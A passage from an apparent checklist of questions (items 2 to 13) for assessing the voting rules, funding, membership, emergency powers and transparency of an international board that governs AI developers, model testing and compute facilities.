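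2. **How few members can pass or block a motion?** Count at full attendance, at the smallest permitted meeting and after recusals. Then assume that each group votes as a bloc.
3. **What does a tie do?** Try every threshold with an evenly divided group, and check whether the wording is "two thirds", "at least two thirds" or "more than two thirds".
4. **Can members change a general rule to win a pending case?** New rules on testing and disclosure should apply only to later models.
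5. **How many allies does a developer need?** Start with the seats developers already hold, and count how many more votes would tie or control their group.
6. **What can money buy?** Look for a payment that creates a veto, for shares without votes that enlarge someone else's percentage, and for members that can stop paying but still vote on the budget.
7. **Who chooses each group's members?** An outsider should not be able to register friendly organisations as voters or reject an awkward candidate.
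8. **Can the board alter one expert verdict or one place in a ranking?** If it can, expect members to trade favours. Check also who appoints the experts and pays for repeat tests.
9. **What can the chair or chief executive do alone?** Every emergency power needs a time limit and a rule against renewing it indefinitely.
10. **How many countries share the most crowded seat?** Find out who pays for that member's staff and translations, and when the board must review the division of seats.
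11. **Who decides which rule applies?** Someone has to judge whether a decision is "major", "routine" or "military". The member that gains from the answer should not be able to settle it alone.
12. **What can a losing member do without a vote?** It might withhold a model, keep the chips on its territory or leave. Look for a notice period, a reserve and, at a compute facility, machines in more than one country.
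13. **What will outsiders be able to see?** They need at least the date of each expert verdict, the date of its publication, the votes on withholding it and any conditions that funders tried to attach.
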